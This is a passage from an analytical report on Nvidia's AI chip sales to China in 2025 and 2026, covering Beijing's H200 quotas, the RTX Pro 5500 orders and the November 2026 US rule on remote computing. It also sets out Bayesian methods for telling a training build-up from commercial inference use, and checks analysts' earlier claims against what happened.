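These prices are better evidence of demand than orders are, because a buyer has to pay them to get the chips. But they are asking prices from one unnamed person, and the unofficial market is small. If Beijing had let the 600,000 chips in, the price would surely have dropped. The high price shows that some buyers badly wanted H200s, but not how many they wanted or whether they planned to use them for training or inference.

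### Nvidia chips for training, Chinese chips for inference

Beijing did make exceptions, reportedly based on how companies planned to use the chips. In July 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get approval to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Reuters repeated this account in November without confirming it independently, so it still depends on The Information's sources.

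If this account is accurate, the policy is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the size of any order. An order total combines what many companies want, and none of them has to choose between training and inference for the whole country. The total also rises when buyers fear a shortage, even if their plans stay the same. A government that admits 200,000 chips when 600,000 are available has to decide which uses will not get enough chips, and it accepts the consequences.

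Beijing seems to have given priority to reducing its dependence on American technology. It held back hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies wanted, while prices on the mainland tripled. It made an exception for training but not for inference, even though demand for inference was growing fast.

This may mean only that Chinese officials thought Chinese chips were a better substitute for Nvidia's in inference than in training, not that they thought training mattered more. But on specifications alone, Beijing should have used its few H200s for inference. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed on paper, so one H200 would replace 1.3 of them in training. In inference, the Institute for Progress put the 910C at 60 percent of the H100's speed, so an H200 would replace at least 1.7.

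But Huawei's chips have had trouble with training. Suppose crashes and weak software reduce the 910C to a third of the H200's useful speed in training, while leaving it at 60 percent in inference. One H200 would then replace three Huawei chips in training but only 1.7 in inference. A government that valued the two uses equally would assign the H200s to training. DeepSeek's reported failure to train its R2 model on Ascend chips would have given officials a good reason to think this way.

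Chinese processors were also in short supply. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that Chinese factories could not yet produce the 910C at scale, and that Huawei's next chip, the 910D, was a step backward. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing capacity at SMIC, a contract chipmaker. The committee favors strict export controls, so it had reason to stress China's weaknesses. But if the report is right, companies told to run their models on Chinese chips could not always get them.

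The reported training quota of 200,000 H200s would equal about 1.34 million H20s in arithmetic speed, almost exactly the number of H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025. A single developer with the entire quota would still have only about 73 percent of the capacity that xAI's Colossus had at the end of 2025.

Officials spoke to several competing companies, and those that received chips got about 10,000 each. This looks more like support for training across the industry than an effort to train one frontier model.

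A rule about use is also hard to enforce, because a company can switch the same H200s between training and inference, and reinforcement learning involves both. The policy shows what officials preferred, but companies may have used the chips differently.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company's sales forecast included no such shipments. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

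There are several possible reasons. The day before, Washington had issued a new rule affecting Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. Nvidia had also just set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Its newly appointed chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were bringing major changes to Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Or Nvidia may have seen little point in sending more chips to Hong Kong while so many were stuck there.

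Chinese demand probably was not the reason, given the prices on the mainland. From that point, a fall in Nvidia's China sales would reflect decisions by Washington, Beijing or Nvidia, and would be almost useless for judging how much computing power Chinese companies wanted.

### More than three million workstation cards

By then, Chinese companies had turned to another chip. Reuters reported on October 20, 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards. At about $11,400 each, the cards would cost more than $35 billion, over twice the value of the H20 orders reported in early 2025. Orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million cards.

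The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card, like the RTX Pro 6000D that Chinese companies had passed over a year earlier, and the two perform about equally well. This time, buyers had lost hope of getting something better. Nvidia had since discontinued the older card, and its price in China had doubled, according to Kwon.

Reuters' three sources said the companies planned to use the new cards mainly for inference. That fits the hardware, because Nvidia did not design the card for large data-center clusters, where thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly. If Washington still applies the bandwidth test it introduced for the H20, the card must also have slower memory and slower links than the H20. It would then suit models small enough to run on one or a few cards. A developer could train a small model on such cards, but they would be a strange choice for a frontier training run.

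The type of chip a company orders is now better evidence of how the company will use it than in 2025. The H20's links between chips were as fast as the H100's, so a company could build a training cluster from H20s if it accepted their slow arithmetic. The links would probably also limit a training cluster built from the RTX Pro 5500.

Inference also explains more of these orders than it did of the H20 orders. ByteDance's traffic in March 2025 would have needed about 138,000 H20s, a tenth of the number ordered by all buyers. By June 2026, its Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day, which would take almost two million H20s under the same assumptions. This estimate is very rough, because video and text need different amounts of computing, and AI agents often resend text whose results the service has already stored. Even so, ByteDance could use a very large number of chips for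 inference.

In other ways, the episode closely resembles early 2025.

| | H20, early 2025 | RTX Pro 5500, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reported buyers | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Chips ordered | About 1.33 million | More than 3 million by those three, more than 6 million in all |
| Value of orders | $16 billion | More than $35 billion for those three |
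| Use that sources gave | Running DeepSeek's models | Mainly inference |
| Washington's position | Allowed until April 9, 2025 | Allowed |
| Beijing's position | No known limit | Unclear |
| Main limit on deliveries | US license requirement | Nvidia's production |
| Share delivered | At most about 29 percent | 5 to 10 percent expected |

In both cases, companies rushed to buy one of the best Nvidia chips they could legally get, and unnamed sources gave reporters a total far above what Nvidia could deliver. Nvidia told customers that it could not guarantee the new orders. One source said it could make at most three million of the cards in 2027, half the number China alone had ordered. Two of the sources expected Nvidia to use much of its share of TSMC's limited capacity for Rubin, its next line of data-center chips.

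In November, Bloomberg valued the orders at $70 billion and reported that only some tens of thousands of cards, or about 1 percent, would arrive over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. The earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent may be higher because it covers a longer period. Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027.

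Because cards were scarce, buyers had a strong incentive to order more than they needed. If Nvidia fills 10 percent of every order, a company that needs 100,000 cards has to order a million. In the extreme case, where all three companies inflated their orders this way, they would have needed only 300,000 of the three million cards they ordered, or 150,000 if Nvidia fills 5 percent. No report shows that they inflated their orders. Doing so would also be expensive if Nvidia demanded full payment in advance, as it did for the H200, because a million cards cost $11.4 billion.

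One smaller order is better documented. Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed on October 13 that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, worth about $230 million at the reported price. It warned shareholders that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

Chinese policy could also block the sales. The three largest buyers want these cards for inference, but Beijing reportedly wants them to use Chinese processors for that work. Officials may let the cards in because Chinese factories cannot meet demand, or they may press companies to cancel orders, as they did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

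## Which observations separate a training build-up from commercial use

An observation is good evidence of a concentrated training effort if it would be much more likely with such an effort than without one. Large orders are not good evidence, whether for the H20 in 2025 or the RTX Pro 5500 in 2026. A company might order many chips because it is short of them for its chatbot, fears a ban or plans a huge training run.

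### Putting a number on a sign

The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change an analyst's mind:

**likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if the explanation is true ÷ chance of it if the explanation is false**

Bayes' rule then updates the odds:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, while a ratio of 25 turns odds of 1 to 10 into 2.5 to 1.

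Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a concentrated training effort was the main reason for the H20 orders. The table shows how learning that orders surged would change the analyst's beliefs. The starting beliefs and the chances of a surge are invented for illustration.

| Main reason for the orders | Belief before | Chance of such a surge | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
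| Concentrated training effort | 10% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Commercial use | 50% | 50% | 25% | 36% |
| Buying ahead for ordinary use | 40% | 90% | 36% | 52% |

The products add up to 69 percent, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The likelihood ratio for a training effort is only about 1.2, because a surge is also likely under the other two explanations.

Now suppose the analyst learns that one company has linked 100,000 H20s at a single site. If the chance of this is 50 percent with a training effort and 2 percent without one, the likelihood ratio is 25, and the analyst's estimate of the probability of a training effort rises from 12 to 77 percent.

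Analysts usually have a report of such a site rather than a direct view of it. If false reports appear 5 percent of the time when no such site exists, the ratio drops to about 7.6. A search that finds nothing barely changes the estimate if it would probably have missed the site anyway. The next table assumes a search has a 10 percent chance of spotting the site. It also adds a second analyst who starts at 30 percent, perhaps because they believe Beijing gives AGI top priority.

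| | Analyst who starts at 10% | Analyst who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| After the surge in orders | 12% | 34% |
| After the surge and a confirmed site | 77% | 93% |
| After the surge and a report of a site | 50% | 79% |
| After the surge and a search that finds no site | 11% | 33% |

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent. A site with 100,000 chips must have a large power supply, so finding both provides little more evidence than finding one. Two articles that rely on the same anonymous source count as one piece of evidence.

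### One buyer or many

A national training effort would need someone to gather the chips, so a single dominant buyer would be a sign of one. In 2025, reporters named three large buyers that compete with one another, and a server maker described many small ones. Blablová and Rahman describe China's AI industry as split among dozens of developers, which state media call the "Hundred Model War". This is fairly good evidence against a national effort. It is weaker evidence against an effort within one company, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could each have trained a strong model on a fraction of their chips.

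Buyer lists can mislead about how chips will be used, because several companies could buy for one project and a single cloud provider could buy for thousands of customers. Buyers also resell chips, as when ByteDance sold some of its stockpile to Tencent and Alibaba.

### One site or many

Chips concentrated at one site are a stronger sign of training, but how strong depends heavily on how many there are. Any large cloud provider might put 3,000 H20s in one building. A site with 100,000 would be much harder to explain without training. Commercial use could still explain it, since ByteDance's traffic in March 2025 would have needed roughly 138,000 H20s.

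Almost nothing was publicly known in 2025 about where the H20s were. Claims of big clusters were also unreliable. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese media wrote about "fake" and "pseudo" 10,000-GPU clusters. Even a confirmed location does not identify the user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that customers can reach many of the systems in its dataset remotely through cloud services.

### High-speed networking

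Purchases of networking equipment may be the best sign of training that could appear in public records. A training run needs fast links among all its chips, while Ant Group's copies of R1 need them only within groups of 32. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts the equipment that connects servers at about 19 percent of a cluster's hardware cost. For 100,000 H20s, that would be roughly $300 million to $450 million, depending on the cost of the servers and any discount. An order of that size might show up in a supplier's accounts.

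In a concentrated training build-up, purchases of networking equipment would rise in step with chip purchases and go to a single site. There is no public breakdown of what H20 buyers spent on networking in 2025. Ant Group's H20 servers had fewer network cards than its H800 servers, but Ant was using the H20s to run models, so this does not show what other buyers did.

The absence of fast networking would be more informative than its presence. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* notes that some owners build clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work requires, and such a site could not efficiently train a frontier model. But a cloud provider might install fast links everywhere so that it can rent the same chips for any purpose.

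### Power and cooling

A company can hide a purchase order more easily than a building full of hot chips. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power demand as:

**power = rated power of a chip × number of chips × 1.82 × facility overhead**

The factor of 1.82 covers the rest of the servers and the network. Facility overhead, mostly cooling, was about 1.14 for AI data centers in 2023. For 100,000 H20s, the formula gives:

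400 watts × 100,000 × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 83 megawatts

The same 83 megawatts could run about 57,000 H100s, which together have almost four times the arithmetic speed of the 100,000 H20s. An analyst who knows only the power supply could therefore badly misjudge how much training a site can do.

Satellite images can show when a site starts operating. The Federation of American Scientists describes them in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* as an independent check on permits and company statements. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI concludes that the first building at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and some of its cooling fans showed the colored smears that moving objects leave in satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that the building had the computing power of 19,000 H100s and 42 megawatts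 of power for its equipment. By August 2026, two more buildings had brought the campus to 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

Matching that first Huawei building's arithmetic speed would take 127,000 H20s, a third of those delivered in the last weeks before the April 2025 cutoff. The chips and their servers would need about 92 megawatts, more than twice as much as the Huawei building, so such a site should be at least as visible from above. But observers would have to know where to look, and they might not have the kind of lead that Huawei's project gave them by beginning with an official ceremony.

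Even at Huawei's Horinger data center, it is hard to infer use from the building. Cottier and Bye (2026) write in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that its servers are designed for both training and inference, and that the campus probably serves many kinds of users.

### Orders from the state

If Beijing told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to hand over chips or reserve them for one model, that would be the strongest sign of a training build-up, because ordinary commercial use would hardly ever lead to it. No such instruction is publicly known from 2025.

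Tencent's behavior suggests that the government had not claimed the company's chips for a national project. In May 2025, its management gave advertising and content recommendations top priority for its chips. The government did intervene in training when it encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for R2, but that steered the company away from Nvidia. When Beijing later rationed H200s by use, it reportedly offered them to several competing companies.

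China's public program to build computing centers also suggests that its computing capacity is dispersed. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes a government-led expansion across many regions and gives an official total of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations a second by June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. Adding up the centers' capacity, or letting customers book them through one website, would not necessarily create a cluster that can train a frontier model.

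A government that pooled chips for a crash program would try to keep the order secret, so the lack of a public order is much weaker evidence against a training build-up than a leaked order would be for one.

### Rental prices

A developer renting chips for a training build-up would probably take large, well-connected clusters first, so their rents should rise faster than those of single servers. A general rise in rents would not help much in telling training from commercial use. ChinaTalk reports that China had spare computing power in 2024, after many companies stopped training new models, and that the surplus was expected to end in mid-2025 as inference grew and models got larger.

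Relative chip prices are more useful for distinguishing training from inference. At the rents StepFun assumed in 2025, each operation cost 2.7 times as much on an H20 as on an H800, so a company that rented H20s more likely wanted their memory for inference than their computing power for training.

StepFun's rental prices are one of the few public clues about what the market valued in the H20, and they favor commercial use, though not strongly. The prices were inputs to a calculation rather than survey results, and a developer that could not find any H800s might have paid the higher price to train on H20s. Rents also exclude the chips that large companies bought and kept.

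### Hardware named in technical papers

Developers sometimes disclose which chips they used to train a model. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware. A paper describing a frontier model trained on 50,000 H20s would be close to proof of a large training effort, since a company would have little reason to invent that claim.

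No training setup published by the end of 2025 used more than 512 H20s, and Tencent's instructions for Hunyuan-Large mentioned the chip only for fine-tuning and running the model. But a company that received H20s in March 2025 would need time to install them, train a model and write it up, so larger training runs may not have been published by then.

Companies also choose what to disclose. In estimating China's training needs, ChinaTalk raised the computing time DeepSeek reported for V3 by half because it thought Chinese developers have strong reasons to understate it, since a low figure makes them look efficient and hides how many chips they need. The adjustment is a guess, but the possible incentive to understate is a reasonable ground for not treating silence about hardware as evidence.

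### The largest H20 sites are unknown

The best public dataset of clusters, from Epoch AI, includes too few of the chips Nvidia designed for China to show whether the H20s were for training or commercial use. In early 2025, it covered roughly 20 to 37 percent of the world's H100s but only about 2 percent of the China chips, the A800, H800 and H20. Nvidia had sold about 1.3 million of those, so the dataset held around 27,000. Even if all of them had been H20s at one site, they would have matched the arithmetic speed of only about 4,000 H100s.

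Epoch AI also hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, partly because Chinese organizations reportedly became less open after American think tanks wrote about them. Because of the rounding, an entry of 10,000 chips could mean anything from 9,500 to almost 15,000.

A newer dataset relies more on satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of those sites are in China and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. The best documented of the three, Horinger, uses Huawei's chips.

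3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* repeats the largest specific claim about H20s, that DeepSeek's training cluster for R1 included 30,000 of them. DeepSeek has not confirmed the number, and it is unclear whether the chips were all at one site. If the claim is right, the H20s had the combined arithmetic speed of about 4,500 H100s, too little for a frontier training run in 2025 without the faster chips used alongside them.

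### Computing power that H20 orders do not show

Locating every H20 would still miss most of China's computing power, which comes from other chips. ChinaTalk estimated the total in 2026 by adding up four sources of supply.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Chips obtained outside licensed trade | 452,000 | 16% |
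| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The H20s account for about 224,000 H100-equivalents of the legal purchases, or 8 percent of the total. The H20s delivered in the weeks before the April 2025 cutoff account for 2 percent. These shares are rough because the total is probably between 1.8 million and 4.8 million, and because H100-equivalents understate the H20's value for inference.

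ChinaTalk's second estimate started from use instead of supply and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the second estimate seems to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk calculated that China's inference needed 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, and divided by 55 percent to allow for idle time, which gave 431,000. It then added 128,000 for training and assumed that the total was 20 percent of all the chips China had. But it defined the 20 percent as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, which already allows for idle time. Dividing only the chips actually running by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million.

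The estimate of 128,000 for training does not depend on that last step. It assumes developers use 298 million H100-hours a year, and that training chips are available for four months at 80 percent utilization. Measured by arithmetic speed, the H20s delivered in the last weeks before the cutoff would have equaled almost half of this training capacity, so they could have mattered to China's training overall. But ChinaTalk expects developers to train on their best chips, such as H800s.

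A national total also combines chips that nobody could use together, and ChinaTalk warns in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that a single figure is incomplete.

Chips that reach China outside licensed trade are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates them at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These are mostly chips that Washington bars from China because they are good at training. 3DTested, drawing on Bloomberg's review of investment documents and tenders, describes plans for 39 data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, 80,500 of them at one site in Xinjiang. The plans do not show that anyone obtained the chips. If the Xinjiang site were completed with H100s, it would have the arithmetic speed of about 540,000 H20s, more than a third of the number China had bought by April 2025.

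Chinese companies also use data centers abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, where they can reach chips that they cannot legally import. ChinaTalk considers a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, the biggest variable in its estimate. It doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay matters for a training run split between China and Malaysia, but not for a run inside one Malaysian data center, which needs fast links only within the site.

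If ByteDance did its largest training runs in Malaysia and served Chinese users at home, its H20 orders would look entirely commercial even while it was building frontier models. An analyst could correctly conclude that the H20s were for commercial use and still miss ByteDance's training build-up. This problem was growing in 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that the computing power Chinese companies access remotely will rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

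### The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad

That forecast came three weeks before Washington tried to close this route. A company headquartered in China already needed a US license to obtain advanced chips for a data center abroad, as BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance in May. But BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So until then, a data center in a third country could rent the same chips to the same company.

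On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule that it says prevents companies from using remote computing to get around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's aim as making it harder for companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

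Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. Under the rule, a seller needs a license if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to get a license.

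The threshold is low enough that about 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each, reach it. In 90 days at 35 percent utilization, they could do about three fifths of the training that a model like DeepSeek-V3 requires. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 together score 2.7 times the threshold.

BIS also adds together data centers that share work as a single network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that experts thought such limits might have to be ten times lower if a customer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters.

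The rule could give US officials some of the evidence that analysts lacked in 2025. Data centers abroad that serve companies in China and the other listed countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers. But a customer's name and total computing power do not show whether the customer is training or running models, and officials might not publish what they collect.

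The rule may also make future chip orders harder to interpret. Months before BIS issued it, Tang and Tran warned that companies might buy more hardware if Washington restricted cloud access while some less advanced chips remained on sale. A Chinese company that loses access to H100s it rents in Malaysia might order more RTX Pro 5500s at home, even if its customers' demand and its training plans don't change.

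## What analysts got right and wrong

In 2025, investors, officials and researchers made confident claims about the H20 without knowing where the chips were or what they ran. By November 2026, enough had happened to check most of these claims. This section compares what should have happened if each claim were true with what did happen. A claim counts as unsettled if outsiders could not see the outcome or if the conditions it depended on never arose.

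### Who had a stake

Nvidia sold the chips, and Nori Chiou, who predicted more demand for inference, is an investor. The firms that forecast a recovery in Nvidia's China sales in July 2025 advise investors. They include Bernstein (quoted in *NVIDIA’s H20 green light may spark billions in recovered China sales*, 2025), William Blair (quoted by TipRanks) and Citi (quoted in Oninvest's *Strong growth momentum*).

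In CNBC interviews on July 15, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (quoted in Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*) and White House AI adviser David Sacks (quoted in Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*) defended the government's decision to reopen sales.

On the other side, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) campaigned for tighter controls. On July 28, 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Lutnick opposing the sales. The letter's 20 signers included think-tank staff, an investor and former officials such as Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. One signer, Tim Fist, had co-written IFP's April article, which the letter cites as evidence, so the letter and the article are not independent. Venkat Somala had worked for the House Select Committee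 on the Chinese Communist Party, which favors strict controls.

| Claim | Who and when | What would bear it out | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient models will reduce demand for AI chips | Investors who sold Nvidia shares, January 2025 | Chip sales fall | Nvidia's data center revenue rose about 3.5-fold in two years | Wrong |
| Wider use will raise demand for inference | Chiou, February 2025 | Use grows faster than efficiency | ByteDance's daily tokens rose 14-fold in 15 months, and chips stayed scarce | Right |
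| Inference capacity is strategic in itself | Somala, March 2025 | Developers use inference to build better models | They did, but Beijing reserved scarce H200s for training | Partly right |
| Fear of a ban drove the H20 orders | MT Newswires and Shilov, April 2025 | Orders exceed current needs, then fall while AI use grows | Both happened, but other causes could explain the fall | Partly right |
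| 1.3 million more H20s are about to reach China | IFP, April 2025 | Nvidia delivers them | About 380,000 arrived before the cutoff | Wrong |
| The H20s will go into supercomputers | IFP, April 2025 | Someone confirms a large H20 cluster | The largest H20 sites remain unknown | Unsettled |
| The H20 is too old or weak to matter much | Sacks and Lutnick, July 2025 | Chinese companies have little use for it | It was weak for training but useful for running models | Partly right |
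| H20 sales will keep China dependent on US technology | Lutnick and Nvidia, July and August 2025 | Companies buy many H20s under the new licenses | H20 sales were about $50 million in the next full quarter | Wrong |
| Reopened sales will bring back $10 billion or more | Bernstein, William Blair and others, July 2025 | H20 revenue recovers within months | It did not | Wrong |
| Investors should leave China out of their forecasts for now | Citi, July 2025 | H20 revenue stays low | It did | Right |
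| China's next frontier models will be built on H20s | Signers of the letter to Lutnick, July 2025 | Sales resume and developers use the chips for such models | Few H20s were sold | Unsettled |
| Beijing is refusing H20s as a negotiating tactic | McGuire, December 2025 | Beijing admits better chips once Washington allows them | Beijing held back most of the H200s | Wrong |

### Errors of fact

The simplest mistake was to count orders as sales. On April 14, 2025, Hausenloy wrote that Nvidia had "sold $16 billion worth" of H20s in the first quarter. The $16 billion was the reported value of the orders, about three and a half times what Nvidia sold before the cutoff. Hausenloy could not have known the sales figure because Nvidia had not yet published its accounts, but the original report had described orders.

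A day later, IFP described 1.3 million H20s as "pending export" and said they would more than double China's existing stock. That would have been about right in January, when China had roughly 1.1 million. By mid-April, Nvidia had delivered about 380,000 more, and the remaining 950,000 or so would have increased the stock by less than two thirds. Washington had also stopped the exports six days before IFP made the claim.

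The timing of IFP's article is defensible because outsiders could not have known about the license requirement before Nvidia disclosed it on April 15. IFP was also trying to prevent the deliveries, though it published too late.

By July, analysts could use Nvidia's accounts. N. Quinn Bolton of the investment bank Needham distinguished sales from lost deliveries, according to Benzinga's *Why Nvidia's China Comeback Could Propel Its Stock To New Heights*. TrendForce (2025) reported that Nvidia might recover more than $10 billion in H20 "write-downs", but Nvidia had written down only $4.5 billion. A figure above $10 billion makes sense only as lost sales.

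Billing data also misled people. Hausenloy cited a rise in Nvidia's Singapore sales from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years as a strong sign that chips were being rerouted to restricted markets, including China. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said that more than 99 percent of the data center computing revenue billed to Singapore that quarter was for US-based customers. This makes the size of the Singapore figure poor evidence of smuggling, but it does not rule smuggling out, because Kress described where customers are based, not where every chip ended up.

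Other errors came from ignoring the type of chip. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had secret access to 50,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware later reported that 50,000 chips were behind DeepSeek's R1 model, but that only 10,000 of them were H100s and 30,000 were H20s. If that breakdown is right, Wang's count was correct, but 50,000 H100s would have had about twice the arithmetic speed of the chips DeepSeek used.

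The letter to Lutnick made a false claim about the H20 that began as a true one. Somala wrote that the H20 produced tokens 20 percent faster than the H100 "at low batch sizes". IFP left out that condition and said that the H20 was 20 percent faster at inference. The signers, citing IFP, told Lutnick that the H20 "outperforms even the H100" for inference tasks. In large deployments of DeepSeek's models, the H20 generated only about a quarter as many tokens per chip as the H100.

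The signers also argued that every H20 shipped to China used scarce resources that could have gone into chips for American developers. Nvidia reportedly already had 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s, and selling those would have taken nothing from American buyers. The argument does apply to the 300,000 H20s, about a third of the total, that Nvidia had just ordered from TSMC. The signers could add that a reliable Chinese market would have encouraged Nvidia to order many more.

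Nvidia made a smaller mistake when Kress told investors in May that the H20 had no market outside China. The company sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere in the quarter that ended in July. At $12,000 each, that is about 54,000 chips.

### Errors of inference

Investors in January 2025 had the facts roughly right but wrongly feared that developers who copied DeepSeek's cheap methods would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 percent on January 27, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, Kahn reported that day.

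The fall could have happened even if most investors thought demand would probably hold up, because a share price reflects less likely outcomes as well as the most likely one. An investor who saw a one-in-three chance of Nvidia's profits halving, and otherwise expected them to hold up, would pay about 17 percent less for the shares.

The best-known reply came the same day from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who cited the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, noticed that when people used a resource more efficiently, they tended to use more of it in total. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, also argued that much cheaper computing would expand its market. Microsoft rents out AI computing power, so Nadella had an interest in the argument being true.

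The paradox does not always hold. Suppose the computing power needed for each answer falls by a factor of *k*, and the price of an answer falls by the same factor. Then:

**new demand for computing ÷ old demand = k^(e − 1)**

Here *e* is the price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price of an answer falls to a tenth and *e* is 1.3, people ask for about 20 times as many answers, and demand for computing doubles. If *e* is 0.7, they ask for only five times as many, and demand halves. The investors who sold and the executives who told them not to worry were in effect disagreeing about whether *e* was above or below 1.

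Nvidia's sales grew, as Nadella expected. Its data center revenue rose from about $31 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2024 to $107.6 billion two years later, according to Nvidia. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, so the company was preparing for more growth. Many investors had changed their minds much sooner. By February 25, 2025, the shares had regained most of their losses and were down 3 percent for the year, Reuters reported.

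The investors were wrong about the direction of demand, but these sales do not prove that the Jevons paradox explains the growth. Developers also kept spending more on training and research, and demand might have grown even faster if models had not become more efficient. Nobody has measured how much efficiency contributed to the growth.

Chiou's prediction, made to Reuters in February 2025, is easier to check because it was about inference. The 14-fold growth in ByteDance's daily tokens supports the prediction, but that growth does not show that running DeepSeek's models explained the H20 orders, which far exceeded what existing services needed.

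The view that fear of a ban drove the orders gained some support in May 2025, when Tencent told investors that it had a strong stockpile. The later collapse in H20 sales adds little further support. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress blamed the missing orders on geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, which are enough to explain the collapse without earlier stockpiling.

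Price reports also leave the purpose of the orders unclear. TrendForce, citing the Chinese news service Cailian, reports that H20 prices rebounded sharply in February 2025 because large buyers valued the chip's combination of cost and compliance with US rules, and that shortages were widespread by March. That is a reason to choose the H20 over other chips, but it does not explain why buyers wanted so many at once. Those who attributed the orders to fear of a ban were probably right about why the orders came when they did, but they had little evidence about what the chips were for.

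IFP and the signers of the July letter inferred the purpose of the orders from their size. IFP's legal argument is fairly sound, but the signers went further and wrote that Chinese AI labs had begun "bulk-ordering H20 chips to develop even more advanced AI models". They cited the $16 billion in orders, but that figure doesn't show how the buyers planned to use the chips. Reuters' sources had said that the buyers wanted to run DeepSeek's existing models.

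Their best reply is that developers also use inference to build better models, but the published projects that did so on H20s were small.

The signers also expected China's military to use H20s and the models that run on them. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (November 2026) reported that procurement records showed a university with military ties buying Nvidia chips the month before. This makes the signers' concern more plausible, but the chips were H200s, and one university's purchase is little evidence of what ByteDance or Tencent did with their H20s.

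### Somala's case for inference

Somala made the most careful argument for a ban. He argued that if inference capacity itself speeds up AI development, a large stock of inference chips matters regardless of who owns it or what they first planned to do with it.

Several of his points have held up. He expected inference chips to stay useful much longer than training chips, so a late ban would leave China with working hardware for years, and engineers were still adapting new models to the H20 in August 2026. He also expected China's scattered data centers to be more useful for inference than for training, which fits how companies such as Ant Group ran DeepSeek's models on small groups of chips.

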